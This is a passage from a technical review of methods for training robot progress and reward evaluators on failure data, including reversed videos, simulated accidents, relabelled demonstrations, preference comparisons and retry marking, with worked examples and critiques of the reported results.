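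A vision-language model then writes a short explanation for each frame. It receives the label as well as the images, so that it describes the reversed stretches as lost progress. SOLE-R1 learns to produce this explanation before its score.

ReWiND and SOLE-R1 both alter videos to imitate a robot undoing its own work. ReWiND's videos end there, while SOLE-R1's can continue to success and so resemble a recovery. Neither method shows a robot standing still. Liang and colleagues' survey lists a method called World Value Models that also repeats frames. If a repeated frame keeps its label, the evaluator gets examples in which time passes without progress.

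### Adding random actions in a simulator

A simulator can carry out actions that no demonstrator took. Schroeder and colleagues start with demonstrations from RoboCasa, a simulated kitchen environment, interrupt them at random moments and run a series of random actions. The attempt then either stops, which imitates a failure, or returns to a later state of the demonstration, which imitates a recovery. For a recovery, they blend the two states over $n$ steps:

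$$s_z = \left(1-\frac{z}{n}\right) s_{\text{deviated}} + \frac{z}{n}\, s_{\text{expert}}, \qquad z = 1, \dots, n$$

If the state includes the cup's position, a dropped cup would glide back into the gripper, which is no more realistic than a fall in reverse.

The interruptions can come at any point, so the robot may drop the cup after a good grasp. Elapsed time would be a poor label for such attempts, so Schroeder and colleagues use distances from the simulator's records. Let $d^{\text{grip}}_t$ be the distance between the gripper and the object, added up over several contact points, and let $d^{\text{goal}}_t$ be the object's distance from its goal. The label $v_t$ is

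$$y_t = (1-\beta)\,d^{\text{grip}}_t + \beta\, d^{\text{goal}}_t, \qquad v_t = \frac{\max(y) - y_t}{\max(y) - \min(y)}$$

The team sets $\beta$, between 0 and 1, for each task.

Suppose the gripper starts 30 cm from the cup, the cup starts 50 cm from its goal on the plate, $\beta$ is 0.5 and there is one contact point. In a complete demonstration, $y$ falls from 40 to 0. Using that range, the formula gives these labels:

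| State | Gripper to cup | Cup to goal | Label |
|---|---|---|---|
| Start | 30 cm | 50 cm | 0 |
| The gripper touches the cup | 0 cm | 50 cm | 0.375 |
| The gripper holds the cup | 0 cm | 50 cm | 0.375 |
| The gripper has carried the cup halfway | 0 cm | 25 cm | 0.69 |
| The cup has fallen beside the plate | 10 cm | 10 cm | 0.75 |
| The empty gripper is over the plate | 50 cm | 50 cm | −0.25 |

These labels are far better than elapsed time for the empty gripper, which now ranks below the start. They also depend on where a dropped cup lands. But they measure distances rather than subgoals, so touching the cup and holding it get the same label until the gripper moves on. Schroeder and colleagues want the evaluator to distinguish these states. A cup lying beside the plate also gets a higher label than one in a firm grip halfway there, which makes sense as a measure of remaining work but not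 of true completion.

As printed, the formula takes the maximum and minimum of $y$ from the trajectory it labels, which would seriously mislabel failures. If an attempt ended at the grasp, the minimum would be 25, and the grasp would get a label of 1. SOLE-R1 usually scores unfinished tasks conservatively, so its training labels probably don't contain many of these errors. Anyone who reuses the formula can avoid them by taking the range from a successful attempt.

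Schroeder and colleagues claim that balancing the completion levels reduced over-optimistic scores, but they give no figures. Their balanced mixture also contains more failures than the expert-dominated mixture they compare it with, so the comparison does not isolate the effect of spreading failures more evenly.

### Cutting videos short and changing the instruction

To train RoboReward, Lee and colleagues change where a video ends or which instruction goes with it, but not the events it shows.

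Clipping imitates attempts that stop early by cutting a successful video at a few set points (early, midway and late) and keeping its instruction. Each clip gets a rating from 1 to 4 based on the state in its last frame. For example, a cup video that ends just before the gripper opens would get a 4.

An evaluator that scores every frame, such as ReWiND, should gain little from clipping, because it already trains on every prefix of each demonstration with the matching label. RoboReward needs the clips because it gives each video a single rating, and every complete demonstration is rated 5.

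To relabel a video, Lee and colleagues keep all of it and write new instructions that it does not fully satisfy. GPT-5 mini describes the video from one frame per second and plans four ways of falling short, each with its own rating, from no success to near completion. A smaller language model, Qwen3-4B, then writes an instruction for each rating. GPT-5 mini checks the set and rejects it if the ratings are inconsistent. For example, if the robot puts a pepper in a pot, an instruction to put it on a shelf makes the video a partial success. For a rating of 4, the robot should miss only a minor requirement, such as keeping a cloth under the object.

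These videos imitate a competent attempt at the wrong task. GPT-5 mini both describes each video and approves its ratings, so if it misjudges where an object ends up, it could repeat the mistake when checking the ratings and miss the error. Lee and colleagues accept some noise in the training labels.

### Making a simulated robot fail

Clipped and relabelled demonstrations contain no physical accidents. Fang, Dong and colleagues (2026) raise this objection in *DenseReward* and produce the accidents in a simulator instead. A planning program, rather than a human expert, chooses a grasp and computes a path to reach, grasp, lift, move and place an object. Fang and colleagues then disturb part of the plan.

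| Type | Disturbance | Label over time | Episodes |
|---|---|---|---|
| Success | None | Rises throughout | 2,303 |
| Collision | The planner ignores obstacles | Rises until the collision, then decays | 2,511 |
| Miss | The gripper aims beside the object | Rises until the failed grasp, then decays | 2,603 |
| Fall | The arm rotates at random while carrying the object | Rises until the drop, then decays | 2,295 |
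| Jitter | Small random movements at every step | Rises, but on a reduced scale | 2,514 |
| Recovery | A collision, followed by a new plan | Drops at the collision, then climbs again | 255 |

A disturbance doesn't always cause the intended failure. For example, the gripper may catch the object even when it aims to one side. The program therefore automatically checks each episode against the intended type of failure. In a miss, the object must hardly move, and in a fall, the robot must first hold it well above the table. The program discards any episode that fails these checks and tries again.

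The labels follow fixed shapes, which makes them easy to produce but less accurate. After an accident, the label decays with time whether or not the situation gets worse. A jittery success gets lower labels than a smooth one in the same states, so the evaluator learns to give lower scores for clumsy movement as well as for lack of progress. That could be useful in a reward, but it makes the scores a less accurate measure of completion.

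Recoveries make up only 2% of these episodes and all follow a collision, so this part of the data has no examples of a robot picking up something it has dropped. Each type of accident also has one standard cause. For example, odd rotations come before every fall, so an evaluator could learn to lower its score when the arm rotates strangely, even if the robot is still holding the object.

### What a reversed video leaves out

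A reversed video can show physically impossible motion, and it contains no real slips, drops or collisions. Zhang and colleagues acknowledge that some of their rewound sequences are implausible, but argue that such sequences won't occur when the evaluator is in use, so its scores for them shouldn't affect a learning agent.

Reversed expert videos may not fully stand in for failures, because the evaluator might learn to recognise their unnatural motion and lower its score only when it sees it. It would do well on other reversed videos, but its score could keep rising when a cup slips in a real failure.

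A better argument for reversal is that it breaks the link between elapsed time and progress. In the example where the gripper closes on the cup and backs away, the clip ends after 45 frames. The clock model from the cup task therefore outputs 0.45 at the end, but the label is 0.15, so it no longer fits the training data. The arm model still fits, and it also passed the Cycle-VOC test.

The other alterations rule out different models. The table shows whether each model's output rises and falls with the training labels.

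| Altered data | Clock model | Arm model | Cup model |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reversed video | No | Yes | Yes |
| Clipped video | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Random actions that make the robot drop the cup | No | No | Yes |
| Simulated missed grasp | No | No | Yes |

None of the three models takes the instruction into account in its current form, so none can detect that a demonstration's instruction has been changed. An evaluator that does use the instruction could still check only that it matches the arm's general movement and ignore whether the gripper is holding anything.

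*FIERCE* (Tan, Tu and colleagues, 2026), a paper on training small robot policies, uses altered videos more cautiously. It describes rewound and mismatched videos as "preference examples, not verified physical failures". Its evaluator learns to rank these videos against others, but its failure labels come from the outcomes of actual attempts, so a reversed success isn't treated as an example of how robots fail.

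### Results with and without the altered data

Three of the teams published figures for their evaluators with and without the extra data. ReWiND's figures are for ranking, where higher is better. RoboReward and DenseReward report errors, so lower is better. RoboReward's errors are in rating steps, and DenseReward's are on a scale from 0 to 1.

| Evaluator | Data removed | Test | With the data | Without it |
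|---|---|---|---|---|
| ReWiND | Reversed videos | Ranking of policy rollouts | 0.82 | 0.56 |
| RoboReward-4B | Clips and new instructions | Error on the full benchmark | 0.845 | 1.450 |
| RoboReward-4B | Clips and new instructions | Error on policy rollouts | 0.806 | 0.797 |
| RoboReward-4B | Clips only | Error on the full benchmark | 0.845 | 1.075 |
| RoboReward-4B | Clips only | Error on policy rollouts | 0.806 | 0.813 |
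| DenseReward | All failures | Error on all test data | 0.081 | 0.131 |

The ReWiND result is the best evidence that reversal helps with failures that a policy produces. Zhang and colleagues trained a separate agent on each of 17 simulated tasks that were new to ReWiND. They took two failures, two near misses and two successes from different stages of each agent's training. The rank correlation for a task is 1 if the average scores of the three groups are in the right order, and 0.5 if two neighbouring groups are swapped. Removing the reversed videos lowered the average correlation by 0.26, equivalent to about nine more such swaps across the 17 tasks.

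However, removing extra instructions written by a language model lowered the ranking score almost as much, to 0.62, even though these instructions have no obvious connection to failure. Part of the effect may therefore come from less varied training data, or from chance, since each group had only two videos.

Tests on demonstrations alone would have been misleading here. On the training tasks, the rank correlation between ReWiND's scores and time was 1.00 with or without the reversed videos. When Zhang and colleagues put a position marker on every frame, the correlation on demonstrations of new tasks rose from 0.79 to 0.85, but the score for ranking rollouts fell from 0.82 to 0.71.

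ReWiND's ability to rank attempts may not carry over to unfamiliar data. Tan and colleagues reprint a result from the Robometer team in which ReWiND's scores have a rank correlation of 0.01 with the quality of attempts, compared with 0.51 for RoboReward-4B's. But RoboReward-4B starts from a large vision-language model, while ReWiND trains a small network on top of fixed image and text features, so the gap is weak evidence about the effect of reversal.

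In RoboReward, training on demonstrations that were clipped or given new instructions greatly reduced the error on the full benchmark but made almost no difference on RoboArena's policy rollouts. Demonstrations carry nearly all the weight in the full benchmark, and the team had altered many of them in the same ways. All versions of the model had also trained on other RoboArena rollouts, which include real failures of the same type of robot. Altered demonstrations therefore seem to add little when such failures are available, but the experiment didn't test how well they work without those failures.

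Training on unaltered successes can also make a reward model less accurate. When trained without the altered data, RoboReward-4B had an error of 1.450 on the full benchmark, compared with 1.032 for Qwen3-VL 4B, the model it started from. Every demonstration in its training data had a rating of 5, and lower ratings appeared only on RoboArena videos. It may have learned to give high ratings to any video that looked like it came from a demonstration dataset.

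Neither clips nor new instructions show a robot losing progress. This may be why, in the benchmark by Liang and colleagues, RoboReward filters finished attempts well but is the worst evaluator at detecting regressions. Its coarse scoring scale probably contributes too.

DenseReward's error was 38% lower when its training data included failures. But the comparison removed every failure, including those from DROID and RoboSuite (another source of simulated tasks), and the new simulated collisions, misses and falls make up only about half of them. Removing all failures also removes more than half of the episodes, so some of the gain could come from having more data.

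The test videos are a weak test of whether simulated accidents can replace real ones, because they come from the same sources as the training videos and are labelled by the same rules. DenseReward's error was 0.081 on its own simulated videos but 0.259 on real videos from DROID. Five of the seven other evaluators had errors above 0.5 on DROID, more than the largest error possible from always answering 0.5, so the labels may differ from what those evaluators learned to measure. Fang and colleagues give only an overall error for the version without failures, so the benefit of including failures is unknown for real videos.

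When DenseReward's scores were added to an existing method for training a real robot, success rose from 60% to 80% at stacking cups and from 40% to 70% at putting a ball in a basket. Each figure comes from ten attempts. The scores seem useful, but the baseline had no such scores, so we can't tell from this comparison whether the simulated accidents were responsible for the improvement.

When Schroeder and colleagues removed the simulated deviations but kept the reversed videos, agents learned to exploit the evaluator by hovering near the object or aligning the gripper with it. An evaluator that tracks the arm would overrate both behaviours, and reversed videos do not correct this.

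## What do real failures and trajectory comparisons add?

Real failures contain the slips, collisions and missed grasps that altered demonstrations can only imitate, but they come without progress labels. Even without scoring progress at each frame, a person who watches a robot drop a cup and push it around the table can still tell that a clean demonstration is better.

An evaluator can train on such attempts without progress labels. It can learn from comparisons between attempts, from negative labels on every part of a failed attempt, from marks at the moments when a robot starts to correct a mistake, or from a rule that lowers its scores on whatever a learning agent does.

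### Comparing attempts

For Robometer, Liang and colleagues use time labels on expert demonstrations and comparisons on failures that have no labels. The network receives an instruction and two videos. It outputs a progress score and a success score for each frame of one video, and the probability $q$ that this video carries out the instruction better than the other. The comparison loss is

$$\mathcal{L}_{\text{pref}} = -\big[\,y\log q + (1-y)\log(1-q)\,\big]$$

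where $y$ is 1 if that video really is better and 0 if the other one is. An output of $q = 0.9$ costs 0.11 when it is right and 2.30 when it is wrong.

The progress loss compares the network's probabilities $\hat p_{t,i}$ for ten progress bins with target probabilities $p_{t,i}$:

$$\mathcal{L}_{\text{prog}} = -\frac{1}{T}\sum_{t=1}^{T}\sum_{i=1}^{10} p_{t,i}\,\log \hat p_{t,i}$$

The targets come from the time label $t/T$, with the weight split between the two nearest bin centres. With equal bins, a label of 0.30 lies halfway between the centres 0.25 and 0.35, so each of those bins gets a target of 0.5. A third loss trains the success score, and the total loss is the sum of the three.

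The team uses failures without labels only in the comparison loss. For example, it pairs the dropped-cup attempt with a demonstration of the same task and sets $y$ to mark the demonstration as better. Other pairs consist of two attempts with different known scores, two videos of different tasks, or a demonstration and a partly reversed copy of itself. Every video has eight frames, so the network cannot use length as a sign of quality.

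No term in this loss sets the progress score of an unlabelled failure. The comparisons affect that score only indirectly, because the progress and comparison outputs share most of the network. Experiments are therefore needed to tell whether the comparisons lower the score.

The training set, RBM-1M, combines expert robot data, videos of people, simulated attempts, and failures from policy rollouts and failure-detection datasets. For testing, Liang and colleagues recorded another 976 trajectories at three institutions. These trajectories cover six kinds of body, including human hands, and three of the six do not appear in RBM-1M.

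The team reports an average gain of 14% in rank correlation over earlier evaluators and a 32% relative gain in separating successful from suboptimal attempts. The 14% appears to refer to VOC, which uses only successful videos. The 32% matches a rise in Kendall's tau from 0.50 for RoboReward-4B to 0.66, but the paper's results table gives 0.64, which would make the gain 28%. Kendall's tau is the number of pairs in the right order minus the number in the wrong order, divided by the number of pairs. Without ties, a tau of 0.64 means 82% of pairs are in the right order, compared with 75% for 0.50. Ties lower tau, which puts RoboReward's five-level scale at a disadvantage.

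When Liang and colleagues trained Robometer on RoboReward's data, its tau was 0.55. About a third of the gain over RoboReward-4B therefore seems to come from the training method, and the rest from the larger dataset.

They also trained versions without the comparisons or without the failures. The simulated robot tasks come from the LIBERO collection. The gap is the average final score of successes minus that of failures.

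| Training | VOC, simulated | Tau, simulated | Gap, simulated | VOC, new scenes | Tau, new scenes | Gap, new scenes |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Progress labels only | 0.96 | 0.63 | 0.11 | 0.93 | 0.31 | 0.08 |
| Comparisons added | 0.90 | 0.74 | 0.22 | 0.95 | 0.54 | 0.24 |
| Comparisons and failures added | 0.98 | 0.92 | 0.46 | 0.94 | 0.64 | 0.32 |

Comparisons help even when the training data include no failures. With pairs drawn only from different tasks and reversed videos, tau on the new scenes still rises from 0.31 to 0.54. VOC hardly changes on those scenes, and in simulation it falls while the ranking of attempts improves, so a test on successful videos would not have shown the benefit.

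Adding failures helps further, although in simulation it also more than doubles the training data, from 1,709 trajectories to 3,638. Even with the full model, the average final score for failures in the new scenes is only 0.32 below the average for successes. Comparisons train the evaluator to judge which attempt is better, but not by how much. This fits Robometer's results on RoboValue, where it usually ranks successes above failures but often fails to detect the error.

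Training on failures from the target setting can greatly improve a reward model. Robometer's tau on the RoboFAC dataset, which contains about 11,000 trajectories with failures and corrections, rose from 0.44 to 0.80 after further training on that dataset. Liang and colleagues trained Qwen3-VL, the general-purpose model that Robometer starts from, on the same data in the same way. Qwen3-VL reached a fairly high VOC of 0.73 but a tau of only 0.10. Failures in the training data were evidently not enough for a model that had not already learned to score robot videos.

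Robometer's scores also worked as the only reward for training a real robot. Training with Robometer raised a pretrained policy's success rate from 20% to 85% within 45 minutes, compared with 55% for RoboReward. On a two-stage task, Robometer raised success from 20% to 70%, while RoboReward brought no improvement. The reward models were also used to detect when an attempt had succeeded, and people only reset the scene. RoboReward often gave its top rating when the robot picked up the wrong object, which ended the attempt early and reinforced the mistake. Each figure comes from 20 trials. The training method steers an existing policy instead of starting from random actions, so the robot probably had less opportunity to find behaviour that Robometer overrates.

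### Negative labels for failed attempts

*Motus2* (Bi, Zhou and colleagues, 2026) presents a robot model in which one network proposes actions, predicts what the cameras will show, and scores the predicted result. The network learns which actions to take only from curated successes, while failed attempts are used to train its prediction and scoring.

A segment of a successful attempt that starts at step $t$ and lasts $\Delta t$ steps gets the label

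$$r_t = \frac{\Delta t}{T-t}$$

where $T$ is the length of the attempt. This is the share of the remaining time that the segment takes up. A segment of a failed attempt gets the same number with a minus sign, and so does a segment in which the robot does something unrelated to the task.

The rule takes little work to apply, but it penalises the parts of a failed attempt that went well. For example, two 100-step attempts, each divided into 10-step segments, might start identically, but in one the robot drops the cup at step 50 and carries on with an empty gripper.

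| Segment starts at | What happens in the failed attempt | Label in the success | Label in the failure |
|---|---|---|---|
| Step 0 | The arm moves towards the cup | +0.10 | −0.10 |
| Step 20 | The gripper grasps the cup correctly | +0.125 | −0.125 |
| Step 50 | The cup falls | +0.20 | −0.20 |
| Step 90 | The empty gripper opens over the plate | +1 | −1 |

The same correct grasp gets +0.125 in a successful attempt and −0.125 in a failed one. If a fraction $q$ of the training examples of this grasp come from failures, its average label is $0.125(1-2q)$, which is 0.05 when 30% come from failures and negative when more than half do. The average reflects how often attempts with this grasp succeeded, so it is closer to an expected return than to a measure of progress.

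The penalty is also largest at the end of the attempt, long after the robot dropped the cup. The label for the segment with the drop depends on when the recording stops. If the operator had stopped at step 60, that label would be −1 instead of −0.20.

These errors may do less harm in Motus2 than in a monitor. Motus2 compares several candidate actions at the same moment, so an error that lowers all their scores equally doesn't change which one scores highest. It could still favour the wrong action if correct actions in the failures share a harmless feature, such as a slower approach, that the evaluator learns to penalise.

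On two real-robot tasks with 20 trials each, Motus2 succeeded 26 times out of 40 without using the scores. Choosing the candidate with the highest score gave 27 successes, training the policy on the scores gave 29, and doing both gave 30. These differences could be due to chance. All four versions use the same evaluator, so the comparison doesn't show what the negative labels contribute. Bi and colleagues also plot the scores for one successful and three failed attempts at screwing in a bulb. In the failed attempts, the scores fall after the robot loses progress, so the labels didn't prevent the evaluator from learning something about when attempts go wrong.

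### Marking where a retry begins

Demonstrations by ordinary operators contain many small mistakes that the operator notices and corrects. *Beyond Monotonic Progress* (Qin, Lu and colleagues, 2026) uses these corrections as training data for a method called ReTVL. Annotators mark only the moment when a correction starts, because they may disagree about when the mistake began or when the robot had fully recovered.

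The method assumes that the value is lowest around this moment. Suppose the operator starts to correct a bad grasp at frame 60. Frames 55 to 65 could then count as the retry, frames 40 to 54 as the period before it, and frames 66 to 80 as the period after. Training pairs a frame from before or after the retry with a frame from the retry itself, and pushes the value $V^+$ of the former above the value $V^-$ of the latter:

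$$\mathcal{L} = -\,e^{-d/\tau}\,\log \sigma\!\left(\frac{V^{+}-V^{-}}{\kappa}\right)$$

Here $\sigma$ is the logistic function, $\kappa$ controls how steeply the loss changes with the difference, and $d$ is the number of frames between the preferred frame and the mark. If $\tau$ is 10, a pair that uses frame 54 has a weight of 0.55, and one that uses frame 45 has 0.22. Distant frames get less weight because they may not be part of the mistake. Outside the retries, the model learns ordinary time labels.

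Qin and colleagues trained the evaluator on 30 annotated trajectories for each of four real-robot tasks and tested it on 20 others. The table gives VOC on clean successes and how often the score before or after a retry exceeds the score during it. The first row gives calculated values for a score that simply rises with time.

| Evaluator | VOC | Before the retry > during | After the retry > during |
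|---|---|---|---|
| Score that rises with time | 1 | 0 | 1 |
| TOPReward | 0.903 | 0.329 | 0.917 |
| Robometer | 0.994 | 0.086 | 0.828 |
| RECAP-Value | 0.985 | 0.296 | 0.854 |
| ReTVL | 0.987 | 0.740 | 0.967 |

Only the test for a fall in score before a retry is difficult, because a score that always rises passes the other test. Robometer's score behaves much like that here, although the model was trained on reversed videos and tracks them well. Learning to detect an obvious reversal evidently doesn't guarantee that a model will detect a slightly misaligned block. The fairest comparison for ReTVL is with RECAP-Value, a value model with time-based targets that the team built itself, because Robometer and TOPReward are general-purpose models. ReTVL's loss also trains it to produce the pattern that the test measures, so some advantage is expected.

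The better scores did help select training data. Weighting demonstrations by the rise in ReTVL's score produced policies that succeeded in 80% of 80 trials, compared with 63% using RECAP-Value's scores and 41% for unweighted imitation.

Like Robometer's comparisons, the retry pairs specify which of two predictions should be higher, but not by how much. The loss keeps falling as the predicted dip gets deeper, so the depth of the dip needn't match how much progress the mistake undid. ReSTEP's targets do specify the size of each dip, but that size depends on how long the error lasts. Qin and colleagues report that simply penalising retries within ordinary progress labels performed poorly.

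The method also depends on somebody correcting the mistake. If a robot misses the cup and carries on with an empty gripper, there is no correction to mark. Failed attempts get a label of 0 at the end, even if the robot stacked two of three blocks. Because the value has to rise after every marked retry, the evaluator could learn to reward corrections that don't work.

### Lowering scores on the agent's own attempts

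An agent that learns by trial and error constantly produces real failures. PROGRESSOR trains its evaluator on the agent's attempts without checking which ones failed. The evaluator predicts a normal distribution over progress, with mean $\mu$. On expert videos, the target for $\mu$ is the time label $\delta$. On the agent's attempts, the target is 0.9 times the evaluator's current prediction, a method called "push-back". The reward is the predicted mean minus a penalty for uncertainty.

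If a state occurs only in the agent's attempts, nothing counteracts the push-back. If the network fits each target exactly, a score of 0.90 falls to 0.81, then 0.73, and reaches about 0.31 after ten rounds. This decline is sensible for a state in which the gripper hides the cup from the camera.

But the agent's attempts also contain correct states, especially once it has learned something. Let $w$ be the share of training weight on a state that comes from the agent's attempts. Under the loss that PROGRESSOR uses, the best mean is the weighted average of the two targets:

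$$\mu = (1-w)\,\delta + 0.9\,w\,\mu \quad\Rightarrow\quad \mu = \frac{(1-w)\,\delta}{1-0.9\,w}$$

*ProgAgent* (2026) uses a harsher version, which pushes scores on the agent's attempts towards a mean of zero with high uncertainty. If it averages the targets in the same way, its mean is $(1-w)\delta$. For a cup over the plate with an expert label of 0.8, the two rules give:

| Share of weight from the agent's attempts | PROGRESSOR | ProgAgent |
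|---|---|---|
| 0% | 0.80 | 0.80 |
| 50% | 0.73 | 0.40 |
| 90% | 0.42 | 0.08 |
| 100% | 0 | 0 |

Correct behaviour therefore keeps part of its score only if it also appears in the demonstrations. If the agent finds a valid method that no expert used, the push-back lowers that method's score as if it had failed.

The penalty on correct states also grows as the agent improves, because the agent visits them more often. This could explain why push-back seemed to hurt performance in the simulated reaching task. The agent's returns peaked after about 10% of training and then declined, but they declined less without push-back. A successful agent can spend most of a reaching attempt at the goal, so goal states may be far more common in its attempts than in the demonstrations.

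A gentler factor than 0.9 might help, or one that changes during training, as Ayalew and colleagues suggest. They compared factors on a single hammering task with one random seed, so their results offer little guidance on other tasks. Excluding successful attempts from the push-back would address the problem more directly, but it requires a success signal.

### The case for collecting bad behaviour

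Tian and colleagues argue that good reward models for robots need data on bad behaviour, and that teams should stop discarding it. They tested ReWiND, GVL with GPT-5, and Robo-Dopamine on RoboArena rollouts, measuring how often each model ranked two attempts at the same task in the same order as human evaluators. For picking up and placing objects, the models' rankings matched the evaluators' on 72–77% of pairs. Agreement fell to the low or mid 60s for reorienting objects and pouring, and to 52–62% for using tools, compared with 50% for random guessing.

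They conclude that the models systematically overrate bad behaviour. The ordering test can't establish this, because a model that scores everything too low could also misorder the same pairs. The direct evidence is individual videos. In one, a robot lifting the lid off a bowl knocks the bowl, which it was told not to do, and all three models' scores keep rising. In another, nuts spill outside the plate while the scores from GVL and ReWiND keep rising.

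The test also adds up a model's scores over each attempt. A failure that stays at 0.5 for 100 frames gets a total of 50, while a success that rises evenly from 0 to 1 over 60 frames gets about 30. If failed attempts tend to be longer, some of the disagreement with people comes from summing over more frames rather than from the scores themselves.

Tian and colleagues tested whether failures help by putting examples of bad behaviour in GVL's prompt, without retraining the model. Written descriptions of common failures made little difference. Adding videos of real failures raised agreement by about 8% on simple tasks such as picking and pushing. Adding a score for every frame of the failure raised it by about 10%, even on pouring and tool use. No such scores existed, so the team used GVL to generate ten sets and kept one that matched the human preference.

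This is good evidence that a model can make better use of a failure it sees than of one it only reads about. It is weaker evidence that failures in particular help, because all three kinds of prompt contain them. A successful example might have helped too, as one demonstration did for ProcVLM-2B. The examples also come from the same tasks as the test, so the gains may be smaller for unfamiliar kinds of failure.

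The paper answers four objections.

- *Pretrained models have already seen failures.* Tian and colleagues reply that web data rarely shows robot failures together with a person's judgement of how bad they are. The poor results of general-purpose models on RoboArena support this, although newer models may do better.
- *The real problem is missing information, such as touch and force.* They reply that people can judge these attempts without it. This is a fair answer for a visible spill, but less so for an insecure grasp, and evaluators who are in the room may see more than the cameras do.
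- *Models should estimate their own uncertainty instead.* They reply that it is extremely hard to calibrate a false-success rate with only successes. This seems right, since the rate is defined over failures. An evaluator could still flag unfamiliar videos without any failures, but it could not tell how many of them were bad.
- *Engineers should write rules that a program can check.* They accept that such rules could complement learned rewards, but note that rules have been hard to scale to open-ended settings.

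They also want simulated failures to complement the real ones. Teams would still have to decide how to label the failures, and the labels can matter as much as the data.

### Lower scores without better judgement

*World Models Dream of Success* (Xu, Hu and colleagues, 2026) studies models that predict where a planned sequence of actions will lead. One of these models also gives the plan a value, much as an evaluator scores a video. After further training on the original data, this model gave values above 0.5 to 79.5% of 484 simulated action sequences that actually fail, a share the paper calls "optimism". The average value was only 0.003 higher for successful sequences than for failing ones, so the values hardly distinguished the two.

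Xu and colleagues' remedy, CureWM, alters the actions in successful demonstrations, for example by loosening the grip or releasing the object too early. It then runs the altered actions and labels each attempt by its actual outcome. Of the 822 altered attempts used for training, 580 still succeeded. In a comparison version, they labelled all 822 as failures.

| Training | Failing sequences with a value above 0.5 | Gap between successes and failures |
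|---|---|---|
| Original data only | 79.5% | 0.003 |
| All altered attempts labelled as failures | 57.9% | 0.103 |
| Altered attempts labelled by outcome | 30.2% | 0.282 |

Labelling everything as a failure lowers optimism, but gives little more than a third of the gap. On the failures used in training, this version's optimism is 10.3%, which is better than CureWM's 16.9%. But it gives successful actions an average value of only 0.147, so someone who checked only for overrated failures would have chosen the wrong version. The main CureWM model had the lowest optimism of four training runs, which ranged up to 43.0%, so its advantage may be somewhat smaller than it appears in the table.

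PROGRESSOR and Motus2 could fail in a similar way, because both penalise some good behaviour. Their rules should reduce false successes, but whether they also separate good behaviour from bad more effectively depends on how often they penalise good behaviour.

CureWM itself raises more false alarms. The share of successful altered attempts with a value of 0.5 or below rose from 31% to 38%, and from 35% to 68% for those with a tilted wrist. On a set of longer tasks, optimism was only 2.5%, but the model rejected 99.4% of the successes. Training on failures can also harm a policy that shares its network with the evaluator. In another simulator, the policy's success at opening a drawer fell from 28 out of 30 attempts to 17 after training on altered grasps. When the team stopped the model from learning to imitate the failed actions, successes rose only to 20.

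Xu and colleagues also compared training on 140 failures from a policy acting on its own with training on 140 failures from altered demonstrations. The successful attempts and the number of training steps were the same in both cases.

| Added failures | Average value, failing sequences | Average value, successful sequences | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| None (original data only) | 0.594 | 0.597 | 0.003 |
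| From the policy | 0.545 | 0.559 | 0.014 |
| From altered demonstrations | 0.463 | 0.587 | 0.124 |

Training on the policy's failures mostly lowered the model's scores for all trajectories. One possible reason is that these failures differed from successful trajectories from the first action, even when both began from the same position. An altered demonstration matches a successful one until the change, so the model can learn which action changed the outcome. However, the test sequences contain the same six kinds of alteration as the training data, which favours training on altered demonstrations. A model trained on a policy's failures might be better at recognising that policy's later failures.
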